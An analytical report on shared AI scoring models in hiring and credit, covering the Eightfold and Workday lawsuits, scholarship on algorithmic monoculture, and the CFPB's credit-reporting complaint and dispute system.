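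Kistler and Bhaumik claim that Eightfold's match scores are consumer reports. If so, before supplying the scores, Eightfold had to get each employer to certify that it had told the applicant about the report in a separate document and obtained permission, and that it would show the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold obtained no such certifications and did not tell employers about their duties. They object to these alleged omissions rather than to a particular error in their profiles, and they say that nobody gave them a copy. They seek damages and a court order on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Eightfold's tools evaluated for a job within the time limits for suing, and they bring related claims under California law.

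Eightfold denies the claims. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, the company told reporters that it does "not scrape social media and the like" and that its platform works on data that candidates share intentionally or that customers provide. After the case moved to federal court, Eightfold asked the judge in April 2026 to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software that employers build into their own personnel systems for internal use, and that the Act does not regulate software that analyses what applicants provide. In its July reply, quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company called the Act "a lasting solution — just to a different problem". The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

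### Is a hiring vendor a consumer reporting agency?

Under § 1681a(f), a consumer reporting agency is a company that, for a fee, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. It counts only if the recipient uses it, or is expected to use it, to decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, employment or certain other things.

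The employment part is the easiest for Kistler and Bhaumik. Employment purposes include promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring. In *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the Act, took the view that a job applicant's education and work record count as personal characteristics when an agency reports them, and that credit scores are consumer reports. Eightfold could reply that a match score describes the fit between a person and one job, and it says in its publications that the score does not stand alone. But employers use the score to decide whom to consider.

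The "assembling or evaluating" test is harder to meet. The CFPB's Circular 2024-06 covers "background dossiers and algorithmic scores" that employers buy. The Kistler complaint quotes the CFPB on two ways a vendor could meet the test. The vendor could collect consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or it could use data from anywhere except the employer that receives the score, including the vendor's other clients or public sources.

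Almost any vendor of a trained scoring model might meet the training test. The outside-data test is narrower and fits the concern about shared models well, because it covers vendors that pool information across employers. It would also cover some of what Eightfold admits doing. The company says it uses data its customers provide, which leaves open whether one customer's data affects an applicant's score at another.

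Jon Polenberg, a trial lawyer who represents businesses, makes the opposing case in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He argues that a company that sells database software does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. He would ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system. In his view, an AI tool only responds when somebody uses it, so the employer generates the score for itself and the vendor furnishes nothing.

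The questions about control are good, and the answers could favour Eightfold if each employer's system is separate. The point about responding on demand is weaker, because Congress regulated credit bureaus even though they also send a lender a report only when the lender orders one.

The Ninth Circuit nearly settled whether software sellers count as reporting agencies, then backed away. In January 2019, according to the law firm Hudson Cook, the court ruled for Fannie Mae after accepting informal FTC guidance that a company does not become a reporting agency by selling software that others use to assemble or evaluate consumer information. Consumer groups and five states urged the court to reconsider. The National Employment Law Project, which advocates for workers, warned that background check companies could escape the Act by automating their work and misstating its purpose.

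In October 2019 the court issued a new opinion that reached the same result for different reasons. It assumed, without deciding, that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information, but held that Fannie Mae's purpose was to tell lenders which loans it would buy, not to supply consumer reports. The court agreed with another federal appeals court that purpose means what the company intends, rather than the effect on consumers. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that Fannie Mae took on a reporting agency's responsibilities when it told lenders about a foreclosure.

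The new reasoning probably helps Kistler and Bhaumik more than the old reasoning did. Eightfold does not hire the people it scores, so it has no transaction of its own that the score could serve. Employers want the score for choosing among applicants, and Eightfold advertises it for that use. The court also noted that Desktop Underwriter relied only on information from lenders and credit bureaus, whereas the plaintiffs say that Eightfold adds information of its own. But under the amended opinion, Eightfold can still argue that an employer using software is not a third party receiving a report.

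Even a vendor that meets the definition might have a defence. The Act excludes reports based solely on "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". The National Law Review suggests that the court may consider this exclusion in Eightfold's case. The exclusion seems to fit résumés poorly, because they mostly describe dealings with other organisations. It might fit a vendor like pymetrics much better, because pymetrics tested applicants itself, with its games. FTC staff applied the exclusion to drug test results that a laboratory sends directly to an employer, since the laboratory ran the test itself. If courts accepted the comparison, a vendor could reuse an applicant's poor result from one game session across many employers without owing the applicant a copy or an investigation, even though such reuse is among the clearest known cases of correlated harm.

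The CFPB rescinded Circular 2024-06 in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the Act, and the circular never bound the courts, so the plaintiffs can still make the same argument from the statute. The withdrawal may matter more to the amount of money at stake, because the fixed sums are available only for wilful violations. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company does not wilfully violate the Act if it followed a mistaken but objectively reasonable reading of it.

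Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's violations were wilful because the Act's certification requirement is clear and published guidance had explained how it applies. But the PayPal and Microsoft applications that they describe in detail all date from July 2025 or later, after the CFPB had withdrawn the circular. A court could find that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency but that its contrary reading of the Act was reasonable. On the federal claim, applicants could then recover only the losses they could prove the company's negligence had caused, and few people can prove that they would have got the job.

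## The case for changing the model or the market instead

If Kistler and Bhaumik win, Eightfold will have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act's procedures but could keep the same scoring model. Some critics conclude that individual rights do not address the cause of correlated harm, and that the law should act on the model or the market instead.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made an early version of this argument in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). The European Union had recently adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that many people read as giving a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Edwards and Veale thought it unclear whether the law gave such a right. They also doubted that the right would help much, because most people lack the time and expertise to act on an explanation, and someone who sees only their own case can't tell whether the system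 treats a whole group badly. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but gain no real power to change anything. They put more hope in duties on whoever builds or runs the system, such as assessing its risks in advance and having outsiders certify it.

Kyle Behm's case supports changing the model or the market. A letter saying that his answers about his moods had lowered his score would have explained his rejections but left the test in place. Still, it would have given his father, a lawyer, information he could use from the start.

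### Arbitrary exclusion at scale

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong the person it affects, unless special circumstances apply. An employer who rejects everyone whose résumé uses a certain typeface is foolish, but the applicant can try the next employer. The wrong arises when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because a person may then lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason.

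On this view, the excluded people have a complaint even if the model is accurate overall, and even if they share no race, sex or other trait that discrimination law protects. If one arbitrary decision is tolerable, the remedy only has to keep the same arbitrary rule from being used everywhere, not remove arbitrary rules from every model.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, starting from legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of equal opportunity. Fishkin discusses an imaginary society where warriors get all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if every child had the same training, the society would offer only one route to a good life, and a fair contest would not help a child with other talents. Fishkin calls a narrow point like this contest a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many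 people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it bars those who fail. Jain and colleagues argue that severe bottlenecks need loosening even when the test is justified.

They then ask what should be plural, since a market could have many employers, many models or many criteria. They conclude that any of these arrangements is acceptable if it gives different kinds of people several real chances at things they value. Ten employers using the same screening software provide no more variety than one. But a single algorithm would be acceptable in a rich society if it rewarded 99% of people and left out a different 1% each year.

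### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness as a remedy, and Jain and colleagues endorse this for markets where models agree or only one is available. Suppose that 100 people apply to the same five employers, which share a model, and each employer can interview 50. The model gives 40 applicants clearly high scores and another 40 clearly low scores. It also scores the 20 in the middle, but it cannot reliably separate them.

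If all five employers follow the scores, the same 50 people get five interviews each and the other 50 get none. If each employer instead interviews the top 40 and draws ten of the middle 20 by lot, it still interviews 50 people. Each person in the middle 20 then has a one-in-two chance at each employer, and a 1 in 32 chance of being passed over by all five. The number of people who get no interviews falls from 50 to about 41 on average.

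Each employer must hold its own draw. If the vendor drew once and stored the result, as pymetrics stored game results, ten people would again be rejected by every employer. Jain and colleagues say that randomising within the bounds of the model's uncertainty leaves the decision-maker no worse off. That is true if scores in the middle band carry no information. If they carry a little, employers could reduce their losses by giving higher scorers better odds.

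The lottery does nothing for the 40 people at the bottom. If a model confidently marks down applicants with bipolar disorder, they fall well below the band, and no employer enters them in the draw. Randomising therefore works better for errors that come from the model's uncertainty than for errors it makes with confidence. In lending, it is also hard to reconcile with the duty to give specific reasons, because the sample refusal forms have no standard phrase for losing a draw.

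### Several models, and audits across employers

Another option is to keep several models in use across a market. Developers can often build models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people, so a vendor could train several and give its clients different ones. Employers could add their own criteria, such as a preference for local applicants. Jain and colleagues suggest that competition law could also help. The FTC could step in where direct rivals use the same hiring algorithm, and the lawsuits alleging that landlords fixed rents through RealPage's pricing software offer a precedent.

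Measurements of errors show that models from different vendors still tend to fail the same people. Using a variety of models also does not protect people from errors in the data, since all the models may read the same false record.

Someone therefore has to check whether the variety among models is real. An ordinary discrimination audit doesn't do this, because it compares groups at one employer. Under a federal rule of thumb, an employer runs a legal risk if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer that selects 50% of men and 38% of women falls below that threshold, because 38 is 76% of 50. But an employer can pass this test while its model rejects the same individuals as other employers' models.

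Jain and colleagues want the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, to collect data on rejections across a whole sector. For example, if hiring software marks down gaps in employment, one employer might see nothing alarming in its own results, while people who had stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness were being rejected across the sector. A regulator that saw the pattern could require a way for applicants to explain the gap.

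Such an audit could also happen before deployment. The auditor would run the new model and those already in use on a sample of past applicants, then count the people every model rejects. The pymetrics researchers did something similar with one vendor's cooperation when they ran hundreds of models on one sample of applicants. Auditing a whole market, though, would require models from competing vendors, which probably only a regulator could demand. The audit would also have to be repeated, because employers can change their cut-offs afterward.

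### How a better model can lead to worse hiring

These remedies need not trade quality for fairness, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their mathematical model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or buy a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer.

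"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that, however accurate two competing firms' recruiters are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose to use, even though together they would hire better people without it. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. It also assumes that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker rival is less likely to have taken the best person.

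A small calculation illustrates the effect, using the Mallows model, a standard formula for error-prone rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 for the recruiters and by 0.46 for the vendor. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

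| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the vendor whatever its rival does, so both buy the ranking. They end up with 1.236 each, compared with 1.241 if both had relied on their recruiters, and the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time instead of 11.6%.

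The second firm needs a good second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare it to a committee that has just hired its top candidate and wants one more person. The committee can take the next name on its list or meet again the following day and re-rank the remaining candidates. Under their first condition, it should meet again, because a new ranking can catch mistakes in the old one. When two firms use the same list, the second firm chooses without a new ranking.

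The loss in this example is tiny, and a much more accurate vendor would remove it. The result shows that a shared model can be more accurate at each firm without improving hiring overall, but not that shared models usually make hiring worse.

### The same number of jobs

Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They first point out that a shared model does not turn one rejection into rejection everywhere when firms compete for the same people, because the runner-up at one firm may be the best person left for the next. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a model.

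If nothing is known about the models, sharing one doesn't make any particular person more likely to go without a job. Suppose that two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. A shared model can rank them in six ways, and C goes without a job in two. Separate models can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and C goes without a job in 12, so the chance is one in three either way. Separate models can also leave out someone whom every firm likes. If each of the 90 firms has a different favourite, a candidate whom they all rank second gets no job.

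This weakens the case for lotteries. In the example with five employers, drawing lots spread the interviews among more people, but it created no jobs. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from the practice or confidence it may give.

They also see an advantage in having one model, because it makes discrimination easier to find and remove. Hiring results then follow directly from a single ranking, whereas with many models the results depend on how the rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire.

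The argument about numbers is sound within its limits, but Creel and Hellman's complaint is mainly about why and how often a person is excluded. Hedden and Raghavan respond to the worry that a shared model would leave the same people jobless year after year. They argue that any decent algorithm takes account of recent work and new qualifications, so its ranking will change. But such a model can still cause lasting harm if it penalises something permanent heavily enough to outweigh those changes, as Behm's test allegedly did. Hedden and Raghavan's models also omit the facts that people do not apply everywhere and that searches can fail when firms pursue the same candidates.

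Hedden and Raghavan take another objection to shared models more seriously. A platform that wrongly rates someone poorly may stop showing them to recruiters, and then it never gets the evidence that would correct the rating. In their simulations, separate models made fewer lasting mistakes of this kind than one model of similar quality. But they prefer a better shared model that combines the information the separate ones would have used. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimates produced the best hires, followed closely by separate rankings and then by an ordinary shared one. They admit this may be impractical, because someone would have to gather all those estimates first.

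### Does the reply hold for credit?

Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to lending because, they say, to a first approximation creditors have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. They concede that separate models will let more people through if every firm accepts anyone whose score passes a fixed cut-off, because there are then more places to fill.

Lending often looks more like the second case. A lender usually decides whether an applicant is likely to repay, and refusing one good borrower does not make the next one a better risk. A lender that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money to lend, as mortgage lenders do by selling loans to Fannie Mae. Unless lenders are short of funds, separate models could therefore give loans to good applicants whom a shared model rejects, without denying loans to anyone else.

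But separate models also give people who will not repay more chances to borrow. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly accept 10% of these applicants. With a shared model, 100 out of 1,000 of them can borrow. With ten independent models, about 650 will find at least one lender that accepts them. Lenders would lose money and respond with higher prices or stricter cut-offs, which would also hurt good borrowers. Using varied models can therefore reduce the number of people shut out more in credit than in hiring, but it also costs more. Renting is closer to hiring, at least in the short run, because a landlord with one flat can accept only one tenant.

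### Mobley v. Workday

Group lawsuits can challenge a shared model without waiting for regulators to act or the market to change. The most advanced example is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform since 2017 and received no offers. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

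Mobley's main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim of intentional discrimination but let this one proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC had backed him. Lin accepted that Workday could be liable if its software took part in employers' decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Workday would not be liable if the software only applied criteria the employer had chosen, as a spreadsheet would.

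In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group suit that people must choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday objected that employers could turn such features off, that the effects would vary between employers, and that some applicants were unqualified. Lin held that the recommendation system was a "unified policy", so whether it disadvantaged people over 40 could be answered once for the whole group. The group includes only people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened.

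Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

The plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the California claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, write that it was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, even if the applicants and jobs were elsewhere. Lin also kept a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Workday told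 Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal.

In July Lin refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

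Hedden and Raghavan claim that one model makes bias easier to find. That advantage exists only if there is one model to test, and Workday denies that there is.

Workday also points out that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applicants will be rejected or hear nothing wherever they apply. A Workday witness testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 13 applications for every offer. Comparing rejection rates by age would be more informative, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not contain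 applicants' ages.

The suit can do several things that a personal dispute cannot. The plaintiffs can challenge a fault in the model without finding a false statement in anyone's file. They can prove the fault with statistics on thousands of applicants, whereas one person has only a handful of rejections. A court can make Workday disclose records that its contracts with employers otherwise keep confidential, and can have notices sent to people who never suspected that their rejections had a common cause. It can also order Workday to stop the challenged practice. To seek that order, applicants need to show only that the software denied them equal footing and that they intend to apply through it again. They do not need to show that they would have got the job, although their qualifications may matter if they want damages.

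Almost four years after Mobley sued, however, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. The outcome also depends heavily on the lawyers. In January 2026 Lin said evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" (Elletson, 2026, *Judge Questions If Workers' Attys Can Handle AI Bias Class*). They disputed this and said the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, might join them.

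Discrimination law also protects only certain groups. If a shared model rejected people everywhere because of the typeface on their résumés, they would suffer the harm that Creel and Hellman describe, but they could not bring a suit like Mobley's unless the typeface rule disproportionately excluded a protected group.

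## The case that dispute rights cost too much and are easily abused

A dispute is free and takes about a month, while Mobley's suit, filed in February 2023, is still undecided. Companies that keep credit records say free disputes invite abuse, because anyone can send a false challenge and the company must pay to answer it.

The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and background check companies, does not ask Congress to repeal the right to dispute. Its president, Dan Smith, says he wants complaint systems to serve people with real problems instead of those trying to game them. But if the industry is right about the scale of abuse, lawmakers should hesitate before giving similar rights to everyone an AI model scores.

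Much of the recent argument concerns complaints rather than disputes. Consumers send disputes to a bureau or furnisher, which must investigate, and complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the company and expects an answer within 15 days, or 60 if the company needs longer. People often complain after a dispute fails, but some complain instead of disputing.

### How many complaints, and who sends them

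The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counts more than 5.6 million complaints from January 2024 to June 2025. Almost 4.8 million were about credit and consumer reporting, and about 3.9 million of those were about Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Complaints about the three bureaus had risen almost 3,000% since January 2020. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) extends the count through the end of 2025.

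| Year | All complaints | About credit and consumer reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | about 155,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 2.7 million |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 5.8 million |

These figures count complaints rather than people. One visit to the complaint form can produce complaints about up to four companies, so Joan Pruitt's one false debt could add four to the total, one about the collector and one about each bureau.

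The rise is also a poor measure of how many disputes the bureaus receive. Representative James Clyburn (2022), who led a House investigation of the bureaus, obtained their own figures. People disputed 109.5 million items directly with the three bureaus in 2019 and 111.6 million in 2021, an increase of 2%, while complaints to the CFPB almost tripled. The dispute figures leave out submissions that the bureaus threw away, but they suggest that much of the early growth in complaints came from people turning to the regulator, not from a surge in challenges overall.

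The credit reporting industry blames credit repair companies for recent complaints. In a July 2025 letter described by ProPublica (2026), Experian argued that the vast majority of these complaints were illegitimate and that it should not have to answer them individually. The CFPB partly agrees, listing credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools among the causes, along with people who complain repeatedly.

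Complaint rates by state give the industry's case some support. In 2025 the CFPB received about 4,300 credit reporting complaints per 100,000 residents of Georgia, and about 150 per 100,000 in Vermont. Errors in credit files are unlikely to be almost thirty times as common in Georgia as in Vermont. Marketing by credit repair firms could explain part of the gap, but so could a larger share of residents with damaged credit.

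The share that third parties send is much less certain. In 2025 companies returned 63,200 complaints to the CFPB, about 1% of those they received, because they believed unauthorised third parties had sent them. They returned another 469,800, or 8%, because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one bureau returned more than 90% of these. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) cites 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024, which covers every complaint that companies returned without a substantive answer. The equivalent for 2025 was 10%.

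All these figures rest on companies' judgments about complaints against them. They may also miss many letters written by credit repair firms, because clients can send those letters under their own names. The figures neither confirm nor rule out Experian's "vast majority" claim.

The CFPB says large language models and AI agents, which can fill in forms without a person, have made the increase in complaints harder to manage, but it does not estimate how many complaints AI wrote. These tools cannot have started the increase, because the number of complaints had almost tripled by 2021 and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. They may have contributed to the doubling in each of the past two years.

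### What abuse costs

Equifax told Clyburn's subcommittee that it received nearly 14 million disputes in 2021 and spent about 699,000 staff hours on them, or about three minutes each. At that rate, a million extra disputes would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 full-time staff for a year. At half an hour each, they would take about 250. Furnishers bear costs too, because the bureaus pass most disputes on to them. The cost objection is therefore fairly weak against disputes as the bureaus now handle them, but stronger against investigations thorough enough to be useful.

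Smith's more serious charge is "credit washing", in which people get accurate bad records removed by claiming that they are false. Smith writes that some credit repair firms and influencers coach customers to describe their own debts as identity theft. This is tempting because bureaus must block debts reported as identity theft within four days and must delete what they cannot verify.

Lenders then pass the losses on to other borrowers. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans of equal size. Nine hundred borrowers have clean records, and 95% of them will repay. The other 100 have a past default on file, and 60% of them will repay. The lender recovers nothing from those who default and has no other costs. If it can tell the groups apart, it breaks even by charging the first group 5.3% interest. If all 100 people with past defaults wash their records, it must charge everyone 9.3%. If only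 ten do, the rate for people with clean records rises to 5.7%.

A false bad record harms one borrower more than washing harms each of the many borrowers who share its cost. A reliable borrower whom the bureau wrongly lists as having defaulted would be charged the second group's rate, which is 67% in this example, or refused a loan. Some washing may therefore be worth accepting to get errors corrected, depending on how much there is, but Smith gives no estimate of the amount. Companies reported relief in 40% of credit reporting complaints in 2025, but some of those complaints may have involved accurate records that no furnisher defended.

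The industry has a good argument for protecting shared records. A score built on many lenders' experience can identify reliable borrowers better than one lender could, which can help some of them get loans. But deleting an accurate debt record makes the score less accurate for every lender that uses it, and so does including a false debt.

### Do explanations help people cheat?

Another objection is that people who learn why a model refused them will change whatever it measures without becoming better risks or better workers. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, and 40 list experience with a certain scheduling program. Of those 40, 32 could do the job, compared with 12 of the other 60. If the employer interviews only people who list the program, 80% of those it interviews will be suitable. If everyone learns the rule and adds the program to their résumé, the figure drops to 44%, and any applicant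 who honestly left it out would be rejected.

This objection applies much less to errors in the data. Pruitt can show that a $2,300 debt is not hers without knowing how many points she lost because of it. Credit law already gives people their file and a few main reasons for a decision, but not the formula. People can also respond to an explanation without cheating. Someone who learns that their card balances are too high and pays them down has become a better risk.

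The objection is stronger when applicants supply the data themselves and nobody can check it. If Kyle Behm had learned that admitting to mood changes lowered his score, he could have denied them next time. But keeping the scoring secret would not protect such a test for long. When many employers use the same test, a coaching company can work out the preferred answers and sell them, and then only applicants who cannot afford coaching answer honestly. A vendor worried about this could replace easily faked questions with samples of real work, and explaining the scores would then help applicants improve.

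### When filters reject real disputes

The bureaus have filtered disputes for years. Under longstanding guidance from FTC staff, they may ignore those sent by third parties without the consumer's authorisation. Clyburn found that they threw away at least 13.8 million dispute submissions on this ground between 2019 and 2021. The true number is higher, because Experian kept no count and TransUnion gave none for 2019.

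The bureaus' tests were crude. Equifax looked for letters with identical language and format from the same postal area. Experian compared ink, fonts and wording. TransUnion instructed staff in its guide to watch for several envelopes of the same size, colour and type, although most people who post a letter use an ordinary white envelope. The CFPB found that the bureaus had rejected legitimate complaints based on the sample letters it publishes for consumers to copy.

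The bureaus were similarly suspicious of complaints forwarded by the CFPB, although the law lets a representative complain on someone's behalf. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) concluded that the bureaus relied on "speculative criteria" and left many people without an answer. By about April 2020, roughly half of the complaints from people who had already disputed an item got only a standard reply about third parties, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

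These findings show that the filters rejected genuine challenges, but not how many. Clyburn asked the CFPB to examine a sample of the discarded disputes, which would have helped to estimate the number.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, seems to be one of the people such filters reject. Her credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus said they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter in which the loan's account manager said she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued all three bureaus the next month.

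### The new complaint form

In January 2026 the Consumer Data Industry Association (2026) asked the CFPB to tighten its complaint form. It wanted a notice telling people to contact the company first, limits on complaints from one internet address or phone number, and more proof of identity. It also asked the CFPB to stop publishing data on individual complaints and to let bureaus have a complaint removed from the totals if the person had never disputed the item. It proposed that organisations with a legitimate reason to file for many people could register.

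About a week later, the CFPB put three warning pages in front of the form. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) quotes the first, which states that "CONSUMERS MUST FIRST DISPUTE INACCURATE OR INCOMPLETE INFORMATION" with the credit bureau. The pages also warn that the CFPB may not process a complaint sent too early, and that such complaints slow down help for others. On the last page, people must attest that their complaint is true, that they have already disputed the item and that 45 days have passed. Everyone has to click through these pages, including people complaining about a bank or a debt collector.

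The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed the change. The Receivables Management Association International (2026), a trade group for debt buyers, asked for stronger checks on identity and on whether a third party has permission to act.

The National Consumer Law Center says no law requires people to dispute an item with a credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB, and it seems to be right. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the CFPB to send the bureaus certain complaints from people who have already disputed an item, and requires the bureaus to review them, but it does not stop anyone else from complaining.

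Some people who complain about credit reporting also have nothing to dispute. In 2024, about 30% of complaints concerned improper use of a report, such as a company looking at one without permission. In 2025, nearly 16,000 complaints were about difficulty submitting a dispute or getting information about one by phone.

It is also hard to check whether someone has already disputed an error. About 90% of people who complain about errors or poor investigations say they have. In mid-2025 Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian usually reported a higher rate than consumers did. The bureaus cover much the same population, so these gaps probably reflect differences in record-keeping more than in customers' honesty. If bureaus could return complaints whenever they found no earlier dispute, the bureau with the worst records might answer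 the fewest complaints.

In June 2026 the CFPB announced that people with online accounts must verify both an email address and a mobile number, and that third parties must disclose their role. It also planned to check postal addresses and was considering letting companies return complaints from users who appear to abuse the system. It did not explain how it would tell abuse from a real complaint, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*.

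The warning pages slow people down more than they slow machines. The National Consumer Law Center estimates that, at a minute a page, six million complaints would take an extra 300,000 hours. An AI agent can click through the pages in seconds and attest to anything.

### What an AI vendor could filter on

An AI vendor that had to accept free challenges would face the same flood, and probably a larger one, because a language model can now write a detailed, unique letter in seconds. The table lists some ways to limit the number of challenges.

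| Filter | What it would stop | Whom it would also turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Reject letters with similar wording or format | Mass-produced letters | People who copy a regulator's sample letter or get help from a legal aid office |
| Limit challenges from one internet address or phone | Simple bulk submissions | People using a library or shelter, and families who share a phone |
| Demand identity documents | Impersonation | People who have moved or whose documents do not match |
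| Require an earlier challenge | People who skip the ordinary process | People whose first attempt failed or left no record |
| Require a code from the rejection notice | Challenges from people the model never scored | People who received no notice |

Similar wording is becoming a less reliable sign that a challenge is false as letter-writing software improves. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 challenges, of which 300 are genuine. A filter that rejects 90% of the false challenges and 20% of the genuine ones would reject 690 in total, including 60 genuine ones (9%). Once senders of false challenges use AI to vary their letters, the filter may catch only 10% of them. It would still reject 60 genuine challenges, which would then make up 46% of all rejections.

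Identity checks can block honest people. The National Consumer Law Center cites a court case in which Equifax refused someone a free copy of their file because their driving licence showed an old address, although other documents showed the current one.

A code on the rejection notice looks more promising. A credit bureau usually has no direct relationship with the people in its files, but an employer already has each applicant's contact details. The employer could send every rejected applicant a single-use code for challenging the decision, and the applicant could give the code to a lawyer or adviser. A credit repair firm could still write the challenge, but it could not invent applicants or challenge one decision hundreds of times. The code would have to come with every rejection, and many employers currently owe applicants no notice. People would also need another way to correct a stored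 profile before they applied.

A vendor of a shared model should be especially reluctant to throw out challenges because they resemble each other. If its model wrongly marks down people with gaps in their employment, hundreds of them may describe the problem in nearly the same words. A filter like Equifax's would discard this evidence of the fault. The vendor could instead group the challenges and test the model once for all of them, which would also be cheaper than answering each person separately. Grouping saves less when the fault is in the data, because the vendor usually has to check each person's record.

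## Do refusal notices help people find the error?

People dispute a record only when they suspect a mistake in it, and in credit the refusal notice is supposed to raise that suspicion. Eric Knight's *AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA* (2020), a student law review note on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lists three things a notice should help people do: contest an unfair decision, correct false information in their credit report, and improve their credit before reapplying. When the data is wrong, correcting the report matters most, but the best experiment is about improving credit.

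### What people do after a refusal

The most detailed survey is more than twenty years old. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 1,578 adults by telephone between July and October 2004, with a response rate of 48%. GAO's *Credit Reporting Literacy* (2005) found that about 60% of respondents had seen their credit report and about a third had obtained their credit score.

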